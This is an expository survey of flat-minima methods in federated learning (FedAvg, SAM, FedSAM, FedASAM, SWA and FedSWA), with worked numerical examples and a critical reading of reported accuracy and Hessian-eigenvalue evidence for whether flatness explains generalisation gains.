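# Flat minima in federated learning: methods, evidence for generalisation and robustness, and the reparameterisation dispute

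## Federated averaging, sharpness and sharpness-aware training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and returns the updated copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the algorithm that most later work builds on.

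Federated models often perform worse on new data than models trained on the same examples in one place, especially when the clients hold very different data. Since 2022, some researchers have tried to close this gap by looking for flat minima. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error called the loss is low. At a minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss further. The minimum is flat if small changes barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. The belief that flat minima give better models goes back to the 1990s, and researchers still dispute it.

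### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights, w_t. Each client k then runs stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a short step the opposite way, and repeats. After several steps it returns its weights, w_k, and the server takes a weighted average:

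w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

Here n_k is the number of examples on client k, and n is the total across the participating clients. Suppose two clients hold 100 and 300 examples and return the values 2.0 and 1.0 for the same weight. The new shared value is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.25.

If every client took only one step, using all its data, this average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled examples. But the clients would then have to communicate after every step, and communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less. They cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting clients take many steps between exchanges, but the average then no longer exactly matches training on the pooled data.

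The average of two good networks may not be good. The same researchers trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg gives every client the same starting point in each round, which is probably a large part of why it works.

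In *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) rewrote the server's average as the old model minus the averaged difference between the old model and the returned ones. They called that difference a pseudo-gradient because the server can treat it as a gradient. In the example above, if the old weight was 1.5, the pseudo-gradient is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.25, and subtracting it gives 1.25 again. FedAvg is thus a gradient step on the server with a learning rate (step size) of 1, and researchers can swap in other learning rates or optimisers.

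### Heterogeneous data and client drift

Real clients hold different data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, so neither collection represents the combined data. The usual names for this are data heterogeneity and non-IID data (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed").

To study heterogeneity in a controlled way, researchers split a standard dataset among simulated clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over proportions. Its parameter α sets how uneven the mixes are. All clients approach the same mix as α grows, and each holds only one class as α approaches 0. Some later papers write the one-class case as α = 0.

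Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as α shrank, compared with 86.0% for centralised training. Adding server momentum, which accumulates past updates, kept accuracy above 75% in the same setting. Momentum doesn't change the clients' data, so much of the lost accuracy was due to the training procedure and could be recovered.

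One cause of the damage is client drift, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explained in *SCAFFOLD*. During local training, each client moves towards the weights that suit its own data. The shared model therefore moves towards the mean of the clients' optima, which need not minimise their average loss. For example, suppose two clients train a model with a single weight w, and their losses are w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2. Their optima are 0 and 1, with mean 0.5, but the average loss is lowest at w = 0.9. If both clients train to completion in every round, FedAvg stays at 0.5, with an average loss of 0.625 instead of 0.225. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift persists even without random sampling, when every client takes part and computes exact gradients.

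Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, attribute the error to clients computing their gradients at different points. After the first local step the clients' models differ, and the average of their gradients is generally not the gradient of the average loss at any of those models. The paper also gives an example where drift does no harm. Two clients with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2 both start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten local steps take them to about +0.65 and −0.65, but their average is still 0, which minimises the average loss. Distance between client models is therefore weak evidence that the shared model is wrong.

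Karimireddy and colleagues proposed SCAFFOLD as a direct remedy. Each client corrects its steps using an estimate of the difference between its own direction and the global one. The method has strong theory behind it, but Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) write in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* that it does not usually outperform plain FedAvg on deep networks, and that FedAvg remains the default. Flatness-seeking methods are based on a different diagnosis, that the problem is the kind of minimum training reaches.

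### The generalisation gap and the measures of curvature

L_S(w) is the loss on the training examples, and L_D(w) is the expected loss on the distribution they came from. The generalisation gap is L_D(w) − L_S(w). Sun and Tao split a model's expected excess loss over the best possible weights into this gap and what they call empirical suboptimality, which is how far the training loss is above its lowest possible value.

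The split matters because federated training often stops early. In *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*, Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with one class per client. The network converged only after they gave it ten times as many rounds. When a method raises test accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, test accuracy alone cannot show whether the method narrows the generalisation gap or simply trains faster.

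Flatness concerns how the loss changes around the current weights. For a small change ε,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where ∇L is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the Hessian term remains. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, adds up the curvature over every direction.

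Sharpness, in the sense used from here on, is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ:

sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

At a minimum, for small ρ, this worst-case rise in loss is about ρ²λmax/2. If the change is random instead, with a standard deviation of ρ in each weight, the expected rise is about ρ² · trace/2. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives both results in a more general form that scales each change by the size of the weight.

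The largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, and the Hessian trace can rank models in opposite orders. A network with 100 weights whose Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of 0.1 has a λmax of 10 and a trace of 19.9. A second network with 100 eigenvalues of 1 has a λmax of 1 and a trace of 100, so it is flatter by λmax but sharper by trace. Real networks may well resemble the first. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) found that the loss around the sharp minima it studied rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space.

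Away from a minimum, sharpness mostly measures slope. For the loss w²/2 at w = 1 with ρ = 0.05, the slope contributes 0.05 to the rise in loss and the curvature contributes 0.00125. Training runs on heterogeneous data often end before they reach a minimum, so a federated model's high sharpness may reflect incomplete training rather than a sharp minimum.

Terms vary between papers. Khandelwal and colleagues use "sharpness" for λmax. They found that during federated training it tends to climb and then settle at a level inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate from 0.005 to 0.01 halved that level. Two models can therefore differ in flatness because they were trained with different learning rates.

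In federated learning, flatness can refer to one client's loss or to the loss over all clients' data. *Locally Estimated Global Perturbations are Better than Local Perturbations* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes sharpness as a function of both the weights and a data distribution. Local sharpness uses one client's model and distribution, while global sharpness uses the shared model and the combined distribution. The usual argument for flat minima concerns global sharpness, because the shared model is what people will use.

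### Why a flat minimum might generalise better

The usual argument for flat minima starts by comparing two valleys. Take a single weight w with training loss L = hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The minimum is at w = 0, and the sharpness there is hρ²/2. Suppose the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.3 because the test examples differ a little from the training examples. The trained model stays at w = 0, where its test loss is h × 0.3²/2. This is 0.45 in a sharp valley with h = 10, but only 0.045 in a flat valley with h = 1.

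This picture assumes that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, stated the assumption formally and checked it on ResNet-110, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted training and test loss along one direction through the trained weights, with the vertical offset between the curves removed. The largest gap between the curves was 0.223. Shifting the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced it to 0.0335, and other directions, models and datasets gave similar results. These results support the assumption reasonably well, although each check covers only one line through a very high-dimensional space.

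The picture also assumes that the shift is equally large in both valleys, which is harder to justify. A steeper loss determines a weight more precisely, so a sharp valley might well move less from one sample of data to the next. If the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, the valley with h = 10 moves by about 0.095 instead of 0.3, and the loss rises by 0.045, the same as in the flat valley, so the flat valley no longer has an advantage. The value of h also depends on the scale chosen for the weights, which has nothing to do with the data.

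He and colleagues found that valleys in real networks are often lopsided, steep on one side and gentle on the other. They proved, under the shift assumption, that weights somewhat towards the gentle side do better on average than the exact minimum of the training loss, so a model's position within a valley can matter as much as which valley it is in.

The same arithmetic also applies to federated averaging, where it needs no assumption about test data. When the server averages the clients' models, it moves each client away from the weights that client had reached. If a client is at its own minimum, a move of 0.3 raises its loss by 0.45 when the curvature is 10 and by 0.045 when the curvature is 1. Flat client minima could therefore make averaging less harmful. However, that benefit would appear in the training loss and would be little evidence about the generalisation gap.

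Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) made an older argument, based on precision, in *Flat Minima*. They described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such regions correspond to simple networks with little expected overfitting, because the weights can be written with fewer digits. To keep the loss within 0.005 of its minimum, w must be accurate to 0.1 in the valley with h = 1 and to 0.032 in the valley with h = 10. The sharp valley therefore needs about 1.7 more bits for that weight. Under theories of description length, models that take fewer bits to describe are expected to generalise better.

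Keskar and colleagues revived the subject when they linked sharper minima to the poorer generalisation of models trained with very large batches, using a measure close to the definition of sharpness above. Researchers still lacked a way to search for flat minima deliberately without much computation.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, supplied one. Their method, SAM, replaces the ordinary training loss with the worst loss nearby:

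minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

This worst loss is the ordinary loss plus the sharpness, so lowering it puts pressure on both. Solving the inner maximisation exactly at every step would cost far too much. SAM instead uses the first-order expansion L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w). Only the product ε·∇L(w) depends on ε. For a fixed length, a product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way, so the best choice is a step of length ρ straight up the gradient:

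ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

SAM then computes the gradient at w + ε and applies it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate.

The loss L = (10w₁² + w₂²)/2 is ten times as curved in w₁ as in w₂. At (0.3, 4), its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.05, SAM's uphill step is (0.03, 0.04), and the gradient at the resulting point, (0.33, 4.04), is (3.3, 4.04). SAM applies this gradient to the original weights, so with η = 0.01 it moves them to (0.267, 3.9596), while plain gradient descent would move them to (0.27, 3.96). SAM's step is 10% larger in the more curved direction, w₁, and 1% larger in the flatter one, w₂.

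The loss hw²/2 has only one minimum, so SAM cannot find a flatter one here, but its behaviour near that minimum shows how it might leave a sharp valley. At w = 0.001 the ordinary gradient is almost zero. SAM instead computes its gradient at 0.051, which gives 0.51 if h = 10 and 0.051 if h = 1. It therefore keeps moving the weights, with steps ten times as large in the sharper valley.

Each SAM update needs two gradients, one to find ε and one to make the step, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary SGD. To account for this, Foret and colleagues let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many passes over the data. SAM still did better. On CIFAR-10, for example, it cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. They found ρ = 0.05 a solid default. In *Beyond Local Sharpness*, Caldarola, Cagnasso and colleagues (2024) point out that when clients in federated learning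 use SAM for local training, they have to do the extra computation themselves. Some of those clients are phones. The procedure has hardly changed since SAM was introduced, and *FedFFT* (2026), a federated method, starts from the same two steps.

In practice, SAM only loosely minimises sharpness. It replaces the true maximum with one linear step, computed on a batch instead of the full training set, and ignores how ε changes with w. When Foret and colleagues accounted for that change, which should have brought the method closer to its stated objective, performance got worse. They also reported that SAM did better when several processors each computed their own ε on part of a batch than when all shared one. Neither result is what one would expect if SAM worked simply by lowering the sharpness of the full training loss.

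### Three questions that people run together

Papers on flat minima often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that flat models generalise well, that training for flatness improves generalisation, and that flatness causes the improvement.

The claim that flat models generalise concerns trained models, regardless of the training method. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which sharpness and test error rise and fall together, from a weak one, in which the flattest models generalise well but some sharp models do too. A sharp model with low test error is evidence against the strong version but not against the weak one.

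Testing whether a flatness-seeking method helps requires two training runs that differ only in the method, with equal tuning and computation. A method that produces a better model under these conditions is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

The hardest question to settle is whether flatness itself improves generalisation, because a training method changes many things at once. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that flatness and good generalisation can occur separately, even in tiny networks. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and the correct label was the product of the first two entries. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained two-layer networks using SAM with a batch size of one.

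They proved that for a plain network without bias terms (constants added inside the first layer), all the flattest models that fit the data generalise, given enough training examples. SAM found such a model. With bias terms added, one possible network memorises the training examples and fails on every unseen input, yet is as flat as any network that fits the data. Another equally flat network makes no errors, so flatness can't be used to tell the two apart, and SAM failed to generalise in this case. A third design used a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. Some flat models of this design also generalise badly, but SAM reliably found one that generalises well, so something other than low sharpness must have guided it.

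These results come from small networks on an artificial task and do not show how often the same thing happens in practice. They do show that an improvement from SAM is not enough to conclude that flatness caused it. Federated learning adds more possible explanations, because a method that changes local training may also reduce client drift or speed up convergence, and either could raise test accuracy without making the shared model flatter.

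## Training experiments with flatness-seeking clients

In 2022 two groups replaced SGD with SAM on the clients. Caldarola and colleagues published in March, and Qu, Li and colleagues followed in June with *Generalized Federated Learning via Sharpness Aware Minimization*. Both groups thought that clients overfit their own small datasets and that flatter client models would combine into a better shared model.

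### FedSAM

FedSAM is FedAvg with one change: during local training, each client takes SAM steps instead of SGD steps, computing both gradients of a step on the same batch of its own data. The server averages the returned weights as before, and the clients send nothing extra. Qu and colleagues write the objective as an average of worst cases:

minimise over w: (1/N) Σ_k max over ‖ε_k‖ ≤ ρ of L_k(w + ε_k)

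where N is the number of clients and L_k is the loss of client k. Each client has its own ε_k, and these can disagree. Suppose two clients have gradients (3, 4) and (−3, 4). With ρ = 0.05 they step uphill by (0.03, 0.04) and (−0.03, 0.04), while their average loss rises fastest along (0, 1). FedSAM therefore acts directly on local sharpness, and any effect on global sharpness is indirect.

FedSAM doesn't remove client drift either. In the earlier example of two clients with optima at 0 and 1, SAM leaves both optima where they are. If both clients train to completion, their average still ends up near 0.5 instead of 0.9.

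### FedASAM

Caldarola and colleagues also tried FedASAM, in which the uphill step depends on the size of each weight. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this step for ordinary training because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions.

Let g be the gradient and T a diagonal matrix with the absolute values |w_i| on its diagonal. ASAM replaces the limit ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, which restricts the relative change in the weights. To find the best step, write u = T⁻¹ε. The first-order rise in loss is then ε·g = u·(Tg), so u should point along Tg, which gives

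ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

For example, with weights (2, 0.5), gradient (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, SAM's step is (0.03, 0.04). For ASAM, Tg = (6, 2) and T²g = (12, 1), so the step is about (0.095, 0.008), which changes the large weight by 4.7% and the small one by 1.6%. Because ρ limits a relative change in ASAM, its values for the two methods are not comparable.

Under this rule a weight of zero would never move, so Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of T. On CIFAR-100, Caldarola and colleagues used a constant of 0.2 with ρ = 0.5. Most weights in a network like theirs are probably well below 0.2. If so, the diagonal entries of T are all roughly 0.2, and FedASAM's step is close to a SAM step of length 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Caldarola and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they increased the constant. A larger constant weakens the scaling but also lengthens the step, so it is unclear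 how much of FedASAM's advantage comes from the scaling. A longer step alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because FedSAM's accuracy fell quickly at high ρ.

### Averaging the shared model over rounds

The third technique runs on the server. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages weights from different points in a single training run. The paper reported that SWA finds much broader optima than SGD, with almost no extra computation.

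In the federated version, the first 75% of rounds proceed as usual. The server then starts a second model, and every c rounds it adds the current shared model to a running mean:

w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of snapshots already in the mean. On CIFAR-100, Caldarola and colleagues started at round 15,000 of 20,000 and took a snapshot every 20 rounds, which makes about 250 snapshots. Within each 20-round cycle the clients' learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and then it jumps back up.

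The clients always continue training from the ordinary shared model, never the averaged one, so the averaging only changes which weights people use at the end.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

Caldarola and colleagues split CIFAR-100 among 100 clients with 500 images each and trained a small network with two convolutional layers. Each participating client made one pass over its data per round. The hardest setting used α = 0 (one class per client) and five clients per round, and the most homogeneous runs used α = 1000.

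The table shows test accuracy with five clients per round, averaged over the last 100 rounds, and two curvature measures for the shared model. λ5 is the fifth-largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

| Method | Accuracy, α = 0 | λmax, α = 0 | λmax/λ5, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 1000 | λmax, α = 1000 | λmax/λ5, α = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 30.25% | 93.46 | 2.00 | 49.92% | 106.14 | 1.31 |
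| FedAvg, two local passes | 24.94% | 110.62 | 2.32 | 48.72% | 118.35 | 1.30 |
| FedSAM | 31.04% | 70.29 | 1.79 | 54.01% | 51.28 | 1.48 |
| FedASAM | 36.04% | 30.11 | 1.80 | 54.81% | 20.19 | 1.27 |
| FedAvg + SWA | 39.34% | 97.24 | 1.49 | 50.98% | 120.02 | 1.39 |
| FedSAM + SWA | 39.30% | 73.16 | 1.56 | 53.90% | 54.20 | 1.61 |
| FedASAM + SWA | 42.01% | 24.57 | 1.51 | 53.86% | 20.49 | 1.30 |

In the hardest setting, FedSAM barely helped, FedASAM added almost six points, and SWA alone added nine. But with nearly identical clients, FedSAM and FedASAM added four to five points and SWA only one. On CIFAR-10 with five clients per round and α = 0, FedAvg reached 65.00%, FedSAM 70.16%, FedASAM 73.66%, and FedASAM with SWA 76.44%. At α = 100, all four reached between 84.4% and 84.9%.

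The FedAvg run with two local passes controls for computation, since SAM needs two gradients per step. It did worse than FedAvg with one pass, so Caldarola and colleagues used the one-pass version as their baseline, which is fair to FedAvg. But the two-pass run doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation, because a second pass also doubles the number of steps a client takes away from the shared model, which probably increases client drift. FedSAM takes the same number of steps as FedAvg with one pass.

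SWA's benefit in the hardest setting came almost entirely from the averaging. Caldarola and colleagues got 38.86% accuracy when they averaged with a constant learning rate, and 30.68% when they cycled the learning rate without averaging. The benefit also depended on when averaging began. Starting at round 1,000 gave 24.53%, worse than no averaging, and starting at round 10,000 gave 36.21%.

With five clients per round and one class per client, each round covers at most five of the 100 classes. Caldarola and colleagues observed that the shared model did very well on classes it had just been trained on but lost accuracy on others. Averaging the model over many rounds smooths out these swings, which would explain why it helps so much here. The gain should then shrink as more clients take part in each round, and it did. SWA added 9.09 points to FedAvg with five clients, 3.00 with ten and 1.26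 with twenty.

### Comparison with centralised training

SAM and SWA also help ordinary training, so the federated gains might just be the usual ones. Caldarola and colleagues therefore trained the same network on the pooled data, where it reached 52.20%. These are the gains in percentage points over the matching baseline, with five clients per round in the federated runs:

| Method | Centralised | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
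|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | +3.02 | +0.79 | +4.30 |
| ASAM | +3.46 | +5.79 | +5.18 |
| SWA | +0.52 | +9.09 | +3.47 |
| ASAM + SWA | +3.76 | +11.76 | +8.74 |

They concluded that heterogeneous federated learning benefits even more from flat minima than training on pooled data does. That holds for most rows, but plain SAM helped less at α = 0 than on pooled data. SWA's gains differ most between the two settings. If SWA worked mainly by finding flatter minima, its gain on pooled data should be larger. A better explanation is that SWA damps the swings between rounds, which pooled training doesn't have.

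Experiments with data augmentation suggest that the model at α = 0 has not yet fitted the combined data. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and Cutout, which masks part of each image, are standard ways to reduce overfitting. On pooled data they added 5.81 and 3.10 points. They also helped at α = 1000, but at α = 0 Mixup lost 0.34 points and Cutout lost 6.01. Caldarola and colleagues attribute these losses to even slower training. Reducing overfitting does little for a model that is still underfitted, and FedAvg at α = 0 needed ten times as many rounds to converge.

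The near-homogeneous runs (α = 1000) are better evidence that SAM improves generalisation. Caldarola and colleagues report that FedAvg converged easily in these runs and then began to overfit, so FedSAM's four-point gain is unlikely to come from faster convergence.

### Other networks, datasets and algorithms

FedASAM's lead over FedSAM did not hold on every network. Caldarola and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-100 split by groups of related classes among 500 clients with 100 images each. After 10,000 rounds with ten clients per round, FedAvg reached 47.03% accuracy, FedASAM 51.10% and FedSAM 53.10%. SWA raised these to 52.70%, 54.25% and 55.44%. With twenty clients per round and no SWA, FedSAM and FedASAM were nearly tied at 53.41% and 53.50%.

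FedAvg's accuracy had more or less stopped improving in these runs. Between rounds 5,000 and 10,000, it rose from 46.60% to 47.03% with ten clients and fell from 46.51% to 45.83% with twenty. Faster training is therefore unlikely to explain FedSAM's advantage of six to eight points, which is probably the paper's strongest evidence for using SAM on the clients.

A larger test used photographs of landmarks, divided among 1,262 clients so that each held one photographer's pictures. After 5,000 rounds, FedAvg reached 61.91% accuracy, FedSAM 63.72% and FedASAM 64.23%. Adding SWA over the last quarter of training raised FedAvg to 66.05% and FedASAM to 67.17%, so SWA again improved FedAvg more than either form of SAM did. Centralised training reached 74.03%.

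Caldarola and colleagues also combined ASAM with methods that target client drift. At α = 0 with five clients per round on CIFAR-100, SCAFFOLD alone stayed at 1.00%, which is chance level for 100 classes. With ASAM it reached 43.65%, above FedASAM's 36.04%. AdaBest, another drift-correcting method, reached 29.90% alone, 39.75% with ASAM, 44.48% with SWA and 51.75% with both. The last figure is within half a point of centralised training without SAM or SWA. The gain from adding both is close to the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the three techniques fix partly different problems. The SCAFFOLD result also shows that ASAM can enable a run to learn when it would otherwise fail, an effect on training stability more than on generalisation.

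### Accuracy against λmax

Caldarola and colleagues argue that FedAvg generalises poorly because it converges to sharp minima, and that SAM, ASAM and SWA help because they lead to flatter ones. Their λmax figures for α = 0 seem to fit this explanation, though their full table fits it less well. At α = 0, λmax falls from 93.5 for FedAvg to 70.3 for FedSAM, 30.1 for FedASAM and 24.6 for FedASAM with SWA, and accuracy rises at each step.

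FedAvg's λmax is high whatever the data split. At α = 1000 it is 106.14, slightly above the 93.46 at α = 0, yet accuracy is almost twenty points higher. Sharpness measured this way can't explain why heterogeneity hurts FedAvg. (The α = 0 model was also still far from convergence, so its λmax isn't the curvature at a minimum.)

The SWA results are another problem for the flatness explanation. At α = 0, SWA raised FedAvg's accuracy by nine points while λmax rose from 93.46 to 97.24. FedAvg with SWA was also more accurate than FedASAM, despite a λmax more than three times as high, but this result depended on the number of clients per round. With ten clients, both methods reached about 39.7%, and with twenty, FedASAM was one point ahead.

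Averaging snapshots of the shared model can lower the loss without changing the curvature. Suppose the loss is hw²/2 and the shared weight w alternates between +1 and −1 from round to round. Each snapshot has a loss of h/2, but their average is w = 0, where the loss is zero. The curvature is h at all three points.

Caldarola and colleagues respond by citing the ratio λmax/λ5, which other researchers have used as a proxy for sharpness. SWA lowered it from 2.00 to 1.49 for FedAvg and from 1.79 to 1.56 for FedSAM. They take this to mean that most of the eigenvalues lie in a region of lower curvature.

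The reported eigenvalues don't support that reading. Dividing λmax by the ratio gives λ5, which is about 47 for FedAvg and about 65 for FedAvg with SWA. The ratio fell because the fifth eigenvalue rose far more than the first. For FedSAM, λ5 rose from about 39 to 47. The loss became more curved in both measured directions for both models, and the lower ratio only means that the largest eigenvalues are closer together. Multiplying the loss by ten would make every eigenvalue ten times larger but leave the ratio unchanged. The fifth eigenvalue is also weak evidence about the bulk of the spectrum, because a network of this size has hundreds of thousands of eigenvalues.

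The ratio also doesn't track accuracy when clients have similar data. At α = 1000, FedSAM has a higher ratio than FedAvg (1.48 against 1.31) but is four percentage points more accurate.

λmax is still related to accuracy. At α = 0, the flatter method is more accurate in 15 of the 21 pairs formed by the seven methods in the table. In the other six pairs, the sharper but more accurate method uses SWA. Among the four methods without SWA, accuracy falls steadily as λmax rises. The simplest reading is that SWA improves accuracy in a way that λmax doesn't measure, while SAM and ASAM lower λmax and raise accuracy together. Results from seven methods on one dataset aren't enough to show whether the lower λmax causes the higher accuracy.

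### FedSAM under milder heterogeneity

Qu and colleagues tested FedSAM under easier conditions. They used 100 clients, each joining a round with probability 0.2, and a Dirichlet α of 0.6. Clients made ten local passes per round instead of one. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a small convolutional network on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to reach 80% validation accuracy on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, or 50% on CIFAR-100.

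| Dataset | Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Standard deviation across clients (validation) | Rounds to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | FedAvg | 95.07% | 84.38% | 4.03 | 43 |
| EMNIST | FedSAM | 95.73% | 84.75% | 3.04 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93.15% | 81.87% | 5.09 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSAM | 94.20% | 83.06% | 3.87 | 269 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 79.57% | 53.57% | 5.40 | 302 |
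| CIFAR-100 | FedSAM | 81.04% | 54.69% | 4.36 | 245 |

FedSAM's gains in validation accuracy are small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The standard deviation across clients fell by a more impressive 19% to 25%, so FedSAM performed more evenly across them. It also reached the targets in 12% to 19% fewer rounds. However, each round requires about twice as much computation from the clients, so FedSAM reduces communication but increases the clients' total computation.

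Qu and colleagues also report training accuracy, which allows a rough check on the generalisation gap. At α = 0.6, the difference between training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.3 points for FedAvg and 11.1 for FedSAM. The corresponding gaps were 26.0 and 26.4 points on CIFAR-100, and 10.7 and 11.0 on EMNIST. FedSAM raised training and validation accuracy by roughly the same amount, so these results give little sign that it narrowed the generalisation gap, though they measure the gap in accuracy rather than loss. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, the gap did shrink, from 14.5 points with FedAvg to 13.1 with FedSAM.

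FedSAM's advantage over FedAvg did not consistently grow as client data became more heterogeneous. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.4 points with identically distributed data, 1.2 at α = 0.6 and 2.4 at α = 0.3. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.1, 1.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

Momentum helped as much without any search for flatness. FedCM, which adds the previous global update to each client's steps, reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in only 136 rounds and 83.30% overall, though it requires sending that update to the clients. Qu and colleagues combined momentum with the search for flatness in MoFedSAM, which reached 83.92%.

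They plotted the loss along two random directions around each trained model as evidence of flatness, and the surfaces looked smoother for FedSAM than for FedAvg. These plots are not comparable with the λmax figures of Caldarola and colleagues, because random directions mostly reflect average curvature and can easily miss the few steepest directions.

The two groups also chose very different values of ρ for FedSAM. Qu and colleagues used 0.5 by default and found 0.6 best on CIFAR-100, while Caldarola and colleagues chose 0.02 to 0.05 on that dataset. Even with a ResNet18, they chose 0.05. A value that works in one setup may therefore be far from the best in another, and a poorly tuned ρ could make FedSAM look ineffective.

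That may matter for a later result that contradicts both papers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data*, found that FedSAM usually does worse than FedAvg when clients' data differ strongly. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, FedAvg reached 45.8% and FedSAM only 40.1%. They describe FedSAM's loss surface here as flat but high, and attribute its lower accuracy to its focus on local flatness.

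Their alternative, FedSWA, returns to averaging in a changed form and reached 50.3%. Clients lower their learning rate during each round and restart it in the next. The server then moves the shared model only part of the way towards the clients' average:

w_{t+1} = w_t + a(v_t − w_t)

where v_t is the average of the returned models and a sets how far the server moves. This is the same as a pseudo-gradient step with a server learning rate of a. Unlike the SWA model of Caldarola and colleagues, the smoothed model here is the one that clients train in the next round. Smaller server steps are not enough by themselves: when Caldarola and colleagues cut FedAvg's server learning rate from 1 to 0.1 in their hardest setting, accuracy after 20,000 rounds dropped from 30.25% to 14.09%.

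## Measurements of flatness at the clients and in the shared model

FedSAM is designed to find flat regions of each client's loss, but people use the shared model. Several groups have therefore measured flatness both at the clients and in the shared model, and have proposed ways to express the difference between the two as a single number.

### Client curvature and shared curvature

In their 2022 experiments on CIFAR-100, Caldarola and colleagues computed λmax for each client's model as well as for the shared model. They measured each client's model on that client's own images, using its weights after local training. When FedAvg trained with one class per client (α = 0), no client's λmax was above 14, while the shared model's was about 94. The clients' models were much flatter at α = 0 than when the clients had similar data, even though the shared model was far less accurate at α = 0.

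They attribute the low client values to the simplicity of the task. A client with only one class can reach a loss near zero by predicting that class for every image. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, flattens as a model becomes confident. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the model's output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a client model may be flat just because it is confident.

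The Hessian of the average loss is the average of the clients' Hessians at the same weights, and the λmax of an average of matrices can't exceed the average of their λmax values. So if the shared model has a λmax of 94, the clients' losses must average a λmax of at least 94 at the shared weights. Each client's loss is flat where local training ended, but that flat region doesn't extend to the shared weights.

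A model with a single weight w shows how flat client models can have a sharp average. Let w be the score for class A over class B, and suppose one client has only examples of A and the other only examples of B. Their losses are log(1 + e^(−w)) and log(1 + e^w). If local training takes the clients to w = 4 and w = −4, each client's loss has a curvature of about 0.018 at its own weight. Averaging the weights gives w = 0, where the curvature is 0.25, about 14 times higher. A model that can't see the inputs should give both classes equal probability, so w = 0 is the minimum of the average loss, and the sharpness there doesn't by itself mean that averaging went wrong.

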